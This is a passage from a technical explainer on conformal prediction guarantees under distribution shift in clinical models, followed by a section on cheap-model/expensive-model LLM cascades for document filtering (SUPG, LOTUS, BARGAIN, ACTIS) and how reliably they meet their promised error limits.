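| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% |

With so few patients, a result as low as logistic regression's in the first column would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Eniolade attributes the shortfall to the model's badly calibrated probabilities, but the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on good calibration.

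The Boston figures are all close to the disease rate. Labelling everyone "disease" would be right for 23 of the 97 patients, or 23.7 percent. Logistic regression had exactly this coverage and gave every patient a single label, so it probably labelled all or nearly all of them "disease". XGBoost returned an empty set for about half the patients, which at least shows that something is wrong. The models could no longer rank patients by risk either. A common measure of ranking, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. All five models had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on the Indian test set, but only 0.48 to 0.58 in Boston. Random ranking would give 0.5.

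The test is small, but it is enough to show that the guarantee failed. Sets with 90 percent coverage would have contained the right label for about 87 of the 97 patients, and these contained it for only 20 to 24. The test can't show how such models would perform in a real deployment. The Boston cohort is a free sample that its publishers released for software development and workshops, which is why Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test. The test also can't separate the effects of the lower disease rate, the missing variables and the different labels. And because all five models were trained on the same patients and tested on the same 97 new ones, their results are not five independent confirmations.

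### A sepsis model in four health systems

A much larger study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), tested a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic says 731 hospitals were using its second version in August 2025. The study tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, including 7,401 that met the criteria for sepsis. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients.

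The model still ranked patients fairly well everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But hospitals would need different alert thresholds. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At such thresholds, between 13 and 26 percent of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. The model did worse at the two referral centres, where patients were more complex and more of them developed sepsis after admission.

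These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria by the end of that hour. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally rank patients less well, and less consistently, in outside tests than the company's own figures suggest.

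### How a 90 percent interval loses its meaning

Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. In the hospital that calibrates it, 80 percent of patients are routine and 20 percent are complex. The prediction is within two days of the truth for 96 percent of routine patients and 66 percent of complex ones, which makes 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 66 = 90 percent overall. Split conformal prediction with a 90 percent target therefore gives every estimate a margin of plus or minus two days.

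Now a referral hospital adopts the model, and its shares of the two patient groups are reversed. Coverage there is 0.2 × 96 + 0.8 × 66 = 72 percent. A new patient's error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. It is more likely to rank among the largest, so the chance that it falls within the 90th smallest of 100 calibration errors is no longer 90 percent. The screen still shows "90 percent" because that number is a setting the developer chose. The hospital can detect the drop in coverage only by checking the new patients' outcomes.

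Correia and Louizos (2025) show in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that the loss of coverage can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. If a hospital's patients are older but the model's errors are distributed as before, coverage doesn't fall.

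*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) separates the effect of cohort shift from that of the conformal method. The researchers tested models that predict death from sepsis from gene activity, holding out each of four patient cohorts in turn. Coverage varied substantially between the held-out cohorts, but it came close to the target when the researchers calibrated on labelled patients from the held-out cohort itself.

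A change in how common a disease is also distorts the predicted probabilities, even if the disease looks the same everywhere. Suppose a set of test results is three times as common in people with kidney disease as in people without it. At the Indian hospital's disease rate, the odds before the test are 250 to 150, so the odds afterwards are 5 to 1, a risk of 83 percent. At the Boston rate, the odds start at 23 to 74, and the same results imply a risk of 48 percent. The order of patients by risk stays the same, so the error is not visible in a study that reports only the ranking. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports such a case. Of the 330 participants used for training, 50.6 percent developed Alzheimer's disease, compared with 17.8 percent of 411 later participants. The AUROC stayed at about 0.87, but the probabilities needed recalibration before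 clinical use.

### Why no method can promise 90 percent to each patient

Even without a shift, coverage is an average, and it can be much lower for some patients, as it was for the farmhouses in the earlier example. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose statements about a drug's effect are right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of those under 25 (*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*). Patients would prefer 95 percent coverage for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

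Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for each individual patient with useful intervals unless it makes assumptions about the data. If features such as blood values vary continuously, no calibration patient matches the new one exactly, and a small enough region around the new patient will almost certainly contain no calibration patients. The true outcomes in that region could be anything, and the calibration data would look the same. A method that guarantees 90 percent coverage there must therefore allow for every possible outcome, however extreme, so its intervals have infinite expected length for almost every patient. With a yes-or-no outcome, the method would have to include each answer at least 90 percent of the time, so it would usually return both.

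One compromise is to promise 90 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients, without saying in advance which groups. A developer can achieve this by raising overall coverage to 99 percent, because even if all the misses fall on one group of that size, they affect only a tenth of its members. If errors are normally distributed, the higher coverage makes the intervals 57 percent wider than at 90 percent. Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do meaningfully better. For groups as small as 1 percent of patients, overall coverage would have to be 99.9 percent, and the intervals would be twice as wide as at 90 percent.

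Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes can make the problem easier. A method can then use data from similar patients to approach individual coverage as the data grow, but the guarantee depends on how well the assumption holds.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

A developer who names the groups beforehand can run the conformal procedure separately in each one, so that patients under 25 get their interval from the errors of other patients under 25. Each group then has at least 90 percent coverage, provided its new members are exchangeable with its calibration members. If groups overlap, the developer can give a patient the widest of the intervals that apply, as Barber and colleagues propose. Every group needs enough labelled cases for calibration.

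Calibrating each group separately also protects against a change in the mix of groups, as long as the errors within each group don't change. In the intensive-care example, routine patients would get an interval narrower than two days and complex patients a wider one, and both intervals would keep their coverage in the referral hospital.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested separate calibration for different patient groups, using data from 106,488 intensive-care patients in 82 hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital from the first day's data. The researchers grouped patients by whether the hospital had recorded a particular measurement, and calibrated and tested on different hospitals. For logistic regression, calibrating each group separately cut the largest deviation from 90 percent coverage in either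 group from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points. When patients were grouped by predicted risk instead, it fell to 1.4 points.

Most of that gain disappeared when You and colleagues examined each hospital separately. The average improvement shrank from 1.9 points to about 0.5 for logistic regression, and from 1.2 points to almost zero for a neural network. Pooling hides errors in opposite directions. If two equally large hospitals have 80 and 100 percent coverage, their pooled coverage is 90 percent, although the first hospital is 10 points below that. A hospital therefore can't infer its own coverage from a result pooled over many hospitals.

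Coverage also differed sharply by outcome. With XGBoost, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5 percent of all patients, but for only 16.1 percent of those who died. Fewer than 11 percent of patients died, so the method could nearly reach its target while missing most deaths. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8 percent, but 63.7 percent of all patients then got a set containing both "survives" and "dies".

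### Reweighting the calibration patients

If only the mix of patients has changed, the old calibration cases are still usable but come in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions by giving each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = frequency of features x in the new population ÷ frequency of x in the old one

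In the intensive-care example, a routine patient gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 and a complex patient gets 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The developer then finds the smallest error size such that patients with errors up to that size hold at least 90 percent of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's weight, which is assigned to an infinite error and corresponds to the "+ 1" in the ordinary procedure. If the prediction is within four days for 99 percent of routine patients and 88 percent of complex ones, an interval of plus or minus four days covers 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 88 = 90.2 percent of new patients.

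Reweighting makes a calibration set effectively smaller, because a few cases carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb is

effective number of cases = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

For 80 routine and 20 complex patients, this gives 100² ÷ 325, or about 31 instead of 100. Coverage then varies more from one calibration set to the next.

Developers rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them without new outcomes by training a classifier to tell new patients from old ones by their features. If the classifier gives a case probability p of being new, the weight is p ÷ (1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using five variables. Ordinary intervals had 90.2 percent coverage without a shift and 82.2 percent after an artificial one. Reweighting raised coverage to 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0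 percent with estimated ones. Estimating weights from the hundred or more variables in a medical record is harder. Even with five variables, one of their classifiers sometimes gave p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities.

The method assumes that patients with the same features face the same risks in both places. The kidney study violated this assumption because "good appetite" described patients in the Indian data but was only a filled-in value in the Boston data.

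When the disease rate changes, the cases need different weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that weights cases by outcome instead of by features. For the kidney data, each patient with the disease would count 23.7 ÷ 62.5 = 0.38 times, and each patient without it would count 76.3 ÷ 37.5 = 2.03 times. This version assumes that the disease looks the same in both places, and the developer has to know or estimate the new disease rate.

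If a new scanner changes how every disease looks, neither set of weights is generally enough. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta studied this problem in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) by adding noise to small photographs in ten classes. With a target of 80 percent, coverage fell from 76 percent under light noise to 30 percent under heavy noise. Their method calibrates on the new images, using the model's predictions as labels, or random labels where the model is unsure. Under heavy noise, it raised coverage to 78 percent, with sets that contained 4.8 of the ten classes on average. On handwritten digits under the heaviest noise, coverage with this method reached only 53 percent.

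### Adjusting the target after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the population changes. Their method watches the outcomes and widens the intervals after misses. For each case t it runs the conformal procedure with its own allowed miss rate, α(t), and then updates that rate:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

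Here α is the miss rate the user wants, err(t) is 1 if the interval missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.10 and the paper's γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the rate by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate settles only when one interval in ten misses.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases whatsoever. Starting from α = 0.10, the share of misses after T cases differs from 10 percent by at most

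(0.9 + γ) ÷ (γ × T) = 181 ÷ T

The guarantee tightens slowly. After 1,000 patients it still allows a miss rate of up to 28 percent, and the bound takes about 18,000 patients to come within one percentage point of the target. In practice the method usually adapts sooner. If three in four sets missed the correct answer, as in Boston, the working rate would fall from 0.10 to zero within about 31 patients. When the rate is below zero, the method returns every possible answer, so the set can't miss. The long-run miss rate can therefore match the target through a mix of wrong sets and sets that are useless because they include every answer.

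Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because fixed-rate intervals clearly failed on them, as with Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals contained the true value close to 90 percent of the time in every two-year window, and they also did well on the other eight stocks. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adds guarantees over shorter periods and a way to adapt when the speed of the shift changes.

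A day's market volatility is known by the evening, but hospitals often wait much longer to learn a patient's outcome. Doctors know within days or weeks whether an intensive-care patient survived, but it can take years to learn whether a patient with mild memory problems develops Alzheimer's disease. The alarm can also change the outcome that the update relies on. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt those same orders. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, so a large effect of this kind is less likely.

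### Auditing with a few new labels

A hospital that can label a modest number of its own patients can keep the model and recalibrate only the threshold, as the sepsis researchers did with their held-out cohorts. This restores average coverage but doesn't make a bad model informative. If a kidney model in Boston ranks patients no better than chance, the policy that maintains coverage with the fewest "either" answers is to answer "no disease" for 42 percent of patients and "either" for the other 58 percent.

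Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, try to get more out of the same labels:

1. Split the newly labelled cases at random into two parts.
2. Run the old model on the first part and record whether each answer is right.
3. Train a small "audit" model to predict, from a case's features and the old model's confidence, whether the old model will be right.
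4. Use the audit model's probability in place of the old confidence. If the old model answers "disease" and the audit model gives it a 70 percent chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70 percent for disease and 30 percent for no disease.
5. Run split conformal prediction on the second part with these probabilities.

The audit model needs less data than a full replacement would because its task is simpler. The method requires no assumption about how the old and new populations differ, but later patients must be exchangeable with the newly labelled ones. It can therefore correct for a shift that has already happened, but not for later shifts. The labelled patients should also be a fair sample. If a hospital labels only patients whom doctors chose to test, the guarantee applies only to patients like them.

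A second version of the method calibrates separately for cases where the audit model predicts that the old model is reliable and cases where it doesn't. This guarantees coverage in both groups, but the guarantee weakens if the audit model puts cases in the wrong group. With a 90 percent target, coverage in a group can fall by as much as 1.1 times the share of all cases misclassified, divided by the group's share of all cases. If 3 percent of all cases are misclassified, the guaranteed coverage drops to 79 percent for a group with 30 percent of the patients and to 24 percent for a group with 5 percent. Zhou and colleagues report that the method covered difficult cases substantially better than existing approaches in experiments on synthetic and real data.

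### Choosing when to raise an alarm

When a doctor should act depends on the harms of false alarms and missed cases, as in the fruit grower's choice about frost, and not on a coverage target. If a missed case causes nine times as much avoidable harm as a false alarm, raising the alarm is worthwhile when the patient's risk exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10 percent. But if the Indian kidney model's probabilities were accurate for the Indian patients and a hospital used them uncorrected on patients with the Boston disease rate, a stated risk of 10 percent would mean a true risk of about 2 percent, and doctors would face many needless alarms.

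Decision curve analysis applies this reasoning to a whole alarm policy, and clinical papers such as *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* use it to judge models over a range of thresholds. For a threshold p, it calculates

net benefit = true alarms per patient − false alarms per patient × p ÷ (1 − p)

The sepsis results depend heavily on the site. Wong and colleagues compared sites at the score that catches 60 percent of cases, a level they chose for consistency rather than by calculating harms. At that score, Michigan would have about 25 true and 163 false alarms per 1,000 encounters, and Oregon Health & Science University about 38 true and 110 false. With p = 10 percent, the net benefit per 1,000 encounters is about 6 at Michigan and 26 in Oregon. If a missed case were only five times as harmful as a false alarm, Michigan would be better off with no alarms,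 while Oregon would still benefit from them.

These figures count each encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If each score could trigger an alarm, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours substantially reduced the total but did not make the remaining alarms more accurate.

### Monitoring after release

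A hospital can detect a collapse like the one in the kidney study with only ten labelled patients. If the true coverage is 90 percent, the chance that five or fewer of the ten prediction sets contain the right label is below 0.2 percent. Smaller declines take much longer to detect. A hospital needs about 250 outcomes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. It needs about another 250 for each group it wants to monitor.

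In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these models as medical devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that covers the whole life of a product. The draft recommends that manufacturers report performance in relevant groups of patients, state the uncertainty of those results, and describe how they will monitor performance after release. Such guidance is not binding, and the draft sets no general coverage level or limit on calibration error. A manufacturer can also report the uncertainty of a model's average accuracy without reporting the uncertainty of an individual patient's prediction.

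Recalibrating a model also raises a regulatory question, because it changes an authorised device. A 2022 law lets manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could cover recalibration at each hospital as new outcomes arrive.

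## Document filtering with a cheap model and an expensive fallback

When a lawyer searches an archive, every document the system will judge is already available. The system can therefore draw its calibration cases at random from the archive, which makes them exchangeable with the remaining documents by design. Its guarantee then needs no assumption about future cases, unlike a guarantee for a hospital, which cannot choose its next patients. Even so, several systems have exceeded their guaranteed maximum error rate because their designers took statistical shortcuts.

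### Two models and two thresholds

Suppose a lawyer has 10,000 contracts and wants to know which contain a promise not to sue. A large language model can read each contract and answer yes or no, but thousands of calls to a leading model are slow and expensive. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) gives 2022 estimates that analysing all of Wikipedia would cost about $300,000 with a commercial AI service and $320 million with human annotators.

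A model cascade reduces the bill by using a second, cheaper model wherever its answer is decisive. Database researchers call the cheap model the proxy and the expensive one the oracle. "Reference model" is a safer name for the second, since it can be wrong. A typical cascade works as follows:

1. The cheap model reads every document and gives it a score between 0 and 1, usually the probability it assigns to "yes".
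2. The system picks a sample of documents and obtains the reference model's answer for each.
3. It uses the sample to choose two thresholds, say 0.2 and 0.9.
4. Documents that score 0.9 or more get the answer "yes", and those below 0.2 get "no". The reference model answers the rest.

This is selective prediction with the reference model as the fallback. The user sets the error limit by choosing an accuracy target T and a failure probability δ, and the system has to ensure that

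P(share of answers that agree with the reference model ≥ T) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the random sample drawn in step 2, so with δ = 0.05 each run has at most a 5% chance of missing the target.

Documents that go to the reference model agree with it automatically, so

accuracy = 1 − share answered by the cheap model × its disagreement rate on that share

If the cheap model answers 60 percent of the contracts and disagrees with the reference model on 5 percent of those, the overall accuracy is 97 percent. The fewer contracts the cheap model answers, the higher its error rate can be while the cascade still meets its accuracy target. With a 90 percent target and 10,000 contracts, the cascade can disagree with the reference model on 1,000 of them. If the cheap model answers only 4,000 contracts, it needs to agree with the reference model on only 75 percent of those.

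### Agreement is not correctness

All of these guarantees define accuracy relative to the reference model. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this kind of guarantee, noted that when the reference is an expensive model, its labels may differ from those a human would give.

Suppose the reference model classifies 92 percent of the contracts correctly and the cascade agrees with it on 95 percent. The cascade's accuracy could be as low as 87 percent, if every disagreement falls on a contract the reference model got right, or as high as 97 percent, if every disagreement falls on one it got wrong. The guarantee holds in either case. A lawyer who wants a guarantee that the classifications are correct has to use human reviewers as the reference, at least for the sample.

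Accuracy is also a poor target when few documents match. If 500 of 10,000 contracts contain the clause, a system that answers "no" every time is 95 percent accurate and finds none of them. Users can instead set a target for recall, the share of matching documents that the system returns, or for precision, the share of returned documents that match. Kang and colleagues worked with biologists who had about nine months of video of flowering bushes. Hummingbirds appeared in less than 0.1 percent of the frames, and the biologists wanted to find at least 90 percent of those frames. Lawyers who must hand over every relevant email in a court case also need high recall.

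### SUPG and LOTUS

Earlier systems set the threshold to the most permissive value that met the target on the sample. When Kang and colleagues tested this method with a precision target of 90 percent, the true precision was below 65 percent in more than half the runs and as low as 20 percent in some.

This is partly due to chance, because a threshold with a true precision slightly below the target will appear to meet it in nearly half of all samples. Trying many thresholds on the same sample makes a bad choice more likely, because the system picks whichever one was luckiest. If 20 thresholds all miss the target and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Thresholds tested on one sample aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5 percent.

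Kang and colleagues' algorithms, called SUPG, add a safety margin for both effects. They also favor likely matches when choosing documents to label. A uniform sample of 400 from a collection where 1 percent of documents match would contain only about four matches. SUPG instead samples each document with probability proportional to the square root of the cheap model's score. Suppose 100 documents score 0.81 and the other 9,900 score 0.01. The square roots are 0.9 and 0.1, so the high scorers have 90 of the total sampling weight of 1,080, and a sample of 400 contains about 33 of them. The algorithm then counts each sampled high scorer as 0.12 of a document and each low scorer as 1.08, which restores the true proportions. It also mixes in some uniform sampling, in case the scores are misleading.

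LOTUS, a widely studied system for putting such questions to collections of documents, builds on SUPG. Its native version sets one threshold for precision and one for recall, and gives each half of the failure probability. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, adapted it to an accuracy target, for which it calculates

lower bound on accuracy = 1 − average error − z × standard deviation of the errors ÷ √m

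where m is the number of labels and z comes from the normal curve (1.645 for δ = 0.05). If a uniform sample of 400 contains 12 disagreements, the average error is 3 percent and the standard deviation is 0.17. The margin is 1.4 points, so the lower bound is 95.6 percent and the thresholds pass a 95 percent target.

The normal curve is a good approximation for large samples with plenty of errors, but a bad one for small samples with none. If the first ten labels all agree with the cheap model, the standard deviation is zero and the lower bound is 100 percent. But a cascade that is wrong one time in ten will show no errors in 35 percent of samples of ten. SUPG has the same weakness, because its guarantee holds only as the sample grows towards infinity.

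### BARGAIN's betting test

BARGAIN, the method in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025), avoids the normal approximation. It starts with the strictest threshold, where the cheap model is most confident. It samples documents above that threshold one at a time, getting the reference model's answer for each, until a test confirms that the cheap model meets the target there. It then moves to the next lower threshold, reusing the earlier labels, and stops when a threshold fails or more labels no longer seem worthwhile.

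The test works like a series of bets. Write X = 1 if the two models agree on a document and X = 0 if they don't, and let m be the required agreement rate. Starting with one unit of money, the running total after n documents is

K = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Xₙ − m))

Each λ is the size of a bet that the next document will show agreement. BARGAIN sets λ from the results so far, making it larger when they have varied little, but never larger than 0.75 ÷ m. The threshold passes as soon as K reaches 1 ÷ δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

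Suppose m is 0.9 and every bet is at the cap, so λ = 0.83. An agreement multiplies the total by 1.083 and a disagreement multiplies it by 0.25. If the true agreement rate is exactly 90 percent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.083 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is 85 percent, the total shrinks by about 4 percent per document on average. A player who starts with one unit in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so a threshold that misses the target has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

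The word "ever" matters because BARGAIN checks the total after every label. An ordinary test's 5 percent error rate applies to one check of a fixed-size sample. Someone who repeats the test after each new label until it succeeds will almost always get a false success eventually. The betting test's error limit holds no matter how many times BARGAIN checks.

It also needs few labels when the cheap model is good. With no disagreements, the total reaches 20 after 38 documents. One disagreement adds about 18 documents, including the one with the disagreement. Hoeffding's inequality, an older bound that ignores how much the results vary, requires 150 documents even with no disagreements.

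Testing the thresholds in descending order also removes the penalty for trying many of them. BARGAIN can end on a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold it reaches passes its test. The probability of this is at most δ, however many thresholds there are.

With a 90 percent accuracy target on eight datasets, BARGAIN usually avoided more calls to the reference model than SUPG, which Zeighami and colleagues had adapted to accuracy targets. BARGAIN avoided 48 percent of the calls on court opinions, compared with SUPG's 24 percent, and 42 percent on game reviews, compared with 3 percent. On film scripts it avoided none, but a version with a separate threshold for each answer avoided 11 percent.

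### Matches in unexpected places

SUPG met its targets on most of these datasets, but Zeighami and colleagues found one recall test where it missed the target too often. That test set a 90 percent recall target on OntoNotes, a text collection in which 2 percent of the items match.

They then built a harder test from 50,000 ImageNet images, of which about 50 matched the query. They sorted the images by the cheap model's score and relabelled 100 consecutive images as matches, for example the 100 with the lowest scores. SUPG missed its recall target in more than 75 percent of runs, although it was supposed to miss in at most 10 percent. In the example, two-thirds of all matches are now among the images that the cheap model rated least likely to match. A uniform sample of 400 images would contain fewer than one of these relabelled matches on average, and SUPG by design samples low-scoring images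 less often than that.

This test is artificial, and real data are unlikely to be so unfavorable. But it shows that SUPG's guarantee depends on properties of the data that the user cannot check cheaply.

Zeighami and colleagues proved that if a method samples high-scoring items at least as often as low-scoring ones and guarantees recall on every possible dataset, its precision must usually be very low when matches are rare. The method can't rule out hidden matches, so it must return nearly everything. On the original ImageNet data, the version of BARGAIN with the full guarantee had a precision of 0.1 percent. Their practical version ignores score ranges where fewer than 2 percent of items match, and its precision was 97.8 percent. Its guarantee doesn't cover matches in those ranges, so a lawyer looking for one unusual email should not rely on it.

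### Four systems on ten workloads

In November 2026, Hou and colleagues published a comparison of four systems on ten yes-or-no questions about 254,369 documents, including medical abstracts, company emails, court opinions and film scripts. The reference model was Qwen 3.6 27B, and three of the systems used the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B as the cheap model. One of these three, Task Cascade, has an AI agent write simpler questions that the cheap model can answer first. The fourth system, ScaleDoc, instead trains a small neural network for each question.

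The reference model often answered "yes" for fewer documents than the small language model's probabilities implied. ScaleDoc's scores were too high for some questions and too low for others. A user therefore can't treat a score of 0.95 as a 95 percent chance that the reference model will answer "yes", or reuse one question's threshold for another.

The target was 95 percent accuracy with a failure probability of 5 percent. Hou and colleagues ran each system 100 times per question, except Task Cascade, which took up to 40 hours for one question and which they ran once per question. They also combined ScaleDoc's scores with the other systems' ways of setting thresholds.

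| System | Runs that met the target | Reference calls avoided |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 982 of 1,000 | 83% |
| BARGAIN | 988 of 1,000 | 49% |
| ScaleDoc | 850 of 1,000 | 51% |
| ScaleDoc's scores, LOTUS's thresholds | 956 of 1,000 | 52% |
| ScaleDoc's scores, BARGAIN's thresholds | 989 of 1,000 | 21% |
| Task Cascade | 8 of 10 | 79% |

The promised 95 percent success rate applies to each question separately. LOTUS failed to reach it on a set of 489 long legal contracts, where it missed the target in 13 of 100 runs, although its total across all the questions makes it look like the best choice. BARGAIN missed the target in no more than three of 100 runs on any question, but it was very cautious with the contracts and avoided only 11 percent of the reference calls there, compared with 82 percent for LOTUS. ScaleDoc reached the promised rate on only four of the ten questions.

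The trade-off between reliability and savings is clearest in the three ScaleDoc rows, because they all use the same scores. Replacing ScaleDoc's own thresholds with BARGAIN's reduced the number of failed runs from 150 to 11 and the savings from 51 to 21 percent.

However, some of the savings that BARGAIN gave up did not make it more reliable. Hou and colleagues used the complete set of reference answers to calculate the largest saving that each system's scores could have allowed. This maximum was nearly the same for LOTUS and BARGAIN, so the difference in their actual savings came from how they set thresholds. The benchmark's version of BARGAIN uses symmetric thresholds, such as 0.1 and 0.9. If the cheap model's "no" answers become reliable at a less extreme score than its "yes" answers, BARGAIN still applies the stricter cut-off to both.

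Hou and colleagues describe their version of BARGAIN as also requiring 95 percent agreement on the documents that the cheap model answers. When the cheap model answers half of all documents, 90 percent would be enough. The original BARGAIN lowers the requirement accordingly.

Avoiding reference calls also doesn't save a proportional amount of money, because the cheap model still reads every document. In the benchmark, input text cost $0.08 per million tokens (word fragments) for the cheap model and $0.29 for the reference model. The cheap model's pass therefore costs 28 percent as much as the reference model's, so a cascade has to avoid more than 28 percent of reference calls to save anything. At these prices, avoiding 83 percent of calls saves about 56 percent of the input cost, and avoiding 49 percent saves about 22 percent, before counting the cost of the labels used to set thresholds.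 Task Cascade cost 3 to 12 times as much as sending every document to the reference model, because its preparation was so expensive.

### Precision and recall together

Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues judged LOTUS much more harshly in *ACTIS* (November 2026). They ran each method 1,000 times on 42 benchmarks, each a combination of data, question and cheap model, and required both precision and recall to reach the target. They called a method unsound on a benchmark only when its failure rate exceeded the allowed level by more than chance could explain. With a target of 95 percent and an allowed failure probability of 5 percent, LOTUS was unsound on 90.5 percent of the benchmarks. In the median case, the lower of its precision and recall was 60 percent.

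ScaleDoc is meant to guarantee a minimum F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but it was unsound on 64.3 percent of the benchmarks. A two-threshold extension of BARGAIN, which its developers released as code, was unsound on none of them.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because an accuracy target is much easier to meet when matches are rare. If 500 of 10,000 documents match and a cascade misses 200 of them but returns no wrong ones, its accuracy is 98 percent and its recall is 60 percent. Hou and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the share of matching documents. The systems' F1 scores differed by more than 20 points when 10 percent of documents matched and by less than 3 points when 90 percent did, while the accuracy of LOTUS and BARGAIN hardly changed. LOTUS's good record in the benchmark is therefore evidence only about accuracy targets.

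Marchant and colleagues also show that a system can look efficient because it misses its guaranteed target. On one set of court opinions, LOTUS sent only 22 percent of the documents to the reference model and missed the target. Even the best possible thresholds, chosen with all the answers known in advance, would have required sending 44.5 percent to meet it.

The valid methods used the reference model far more often on the same data. BARGAIN used it for 94 percent of the opinions, and Marchant and colleagues' own method, ACTIS, for 80 percent. This collection has only 1,000 documents, and the number of labels needed to certify a threshold depends little on the size of the collection. On a video collection of 973,085 frames, ACTIS used the reference model for 45 percent of the frames and BARGAIN for 82 percent, where the best possible figure was 35 percent.

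To reduce reference calls, ACTIS more often samples documents that are likely to affect the estimates of precision and recall, and it stops requesting labels once another batch would use more calls than it is likely to save. It matched or beat BARGAIN on 39 of the 42 benchmarks and used as few as one-fifth as many reference calls.

The reduction in calls comes with a weaker theoretical guarantee, because ACTIS's default test relies on a large-sample approximation, like SUPG's. Three added checks prevent the test from accepting a threshold after a short lucky streak. It was never unsound in the experiments with these checks, but without them it was unsound in up to 3.6 percent of the settings, and at δ = 0.05 it failed in as many as 23 percent of runs. A second version uses a betting test and keeps the strict guarantee, but usually needs more calls.

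### Why bad scores waste money but don't break a valid promise

BARGAIN uses scores only to set the order in which it considers documents, not as probabilities. It uses the reference model's labels to decide whether a threshold passes. If the scores are poor, fewer thresholds pass and more documents go to the reference model, whose answers count as correct.

Suppose the cheap model agrees with the reference model on 9,000 of 10,000 documents, and the user wants 95 percent accuracy, which allows 500 disagreements. If its scores are useless, every group of documents contains 10 percent disagreements, so the cheap model can answer at most 5,000. Now suppose the scores separate 6,000 documents with 2 percent disagreements from 4,000 with 22 percent. The first group uses up 120 of the allowed 500, and the remaining 380 cover about 1,700 documents from the second group. The cheap model can answer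 roughly 7,700 documents, and the accuracy in both cases is 95 percent. (A real system would answer somewhat fewer, because it has to leave a margin for sampling error.)

An exaggerated score does no harm by itself. If every document that deserves 0.7 gets 0.9 instead, and the order stays the same, the threshold chosen from the sample will just be higher. Overconfidence raises costs when it changes the order, or when a design such as the symmetric thresholds makes the cutoff at one end of the scale determine the cutoff at the other. It is dangerous when a system accepts every score above 0.95 without checking.

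Zeighami and colleagues confirmed that noisy scores make BARGAIN less useful. As they added more random noise to the scores for game reviews, BARGAIN's advantage shrank until it did no better than a simple method that used uniform sampling and Hoeffding's inequality.

### How many labels a promise needs

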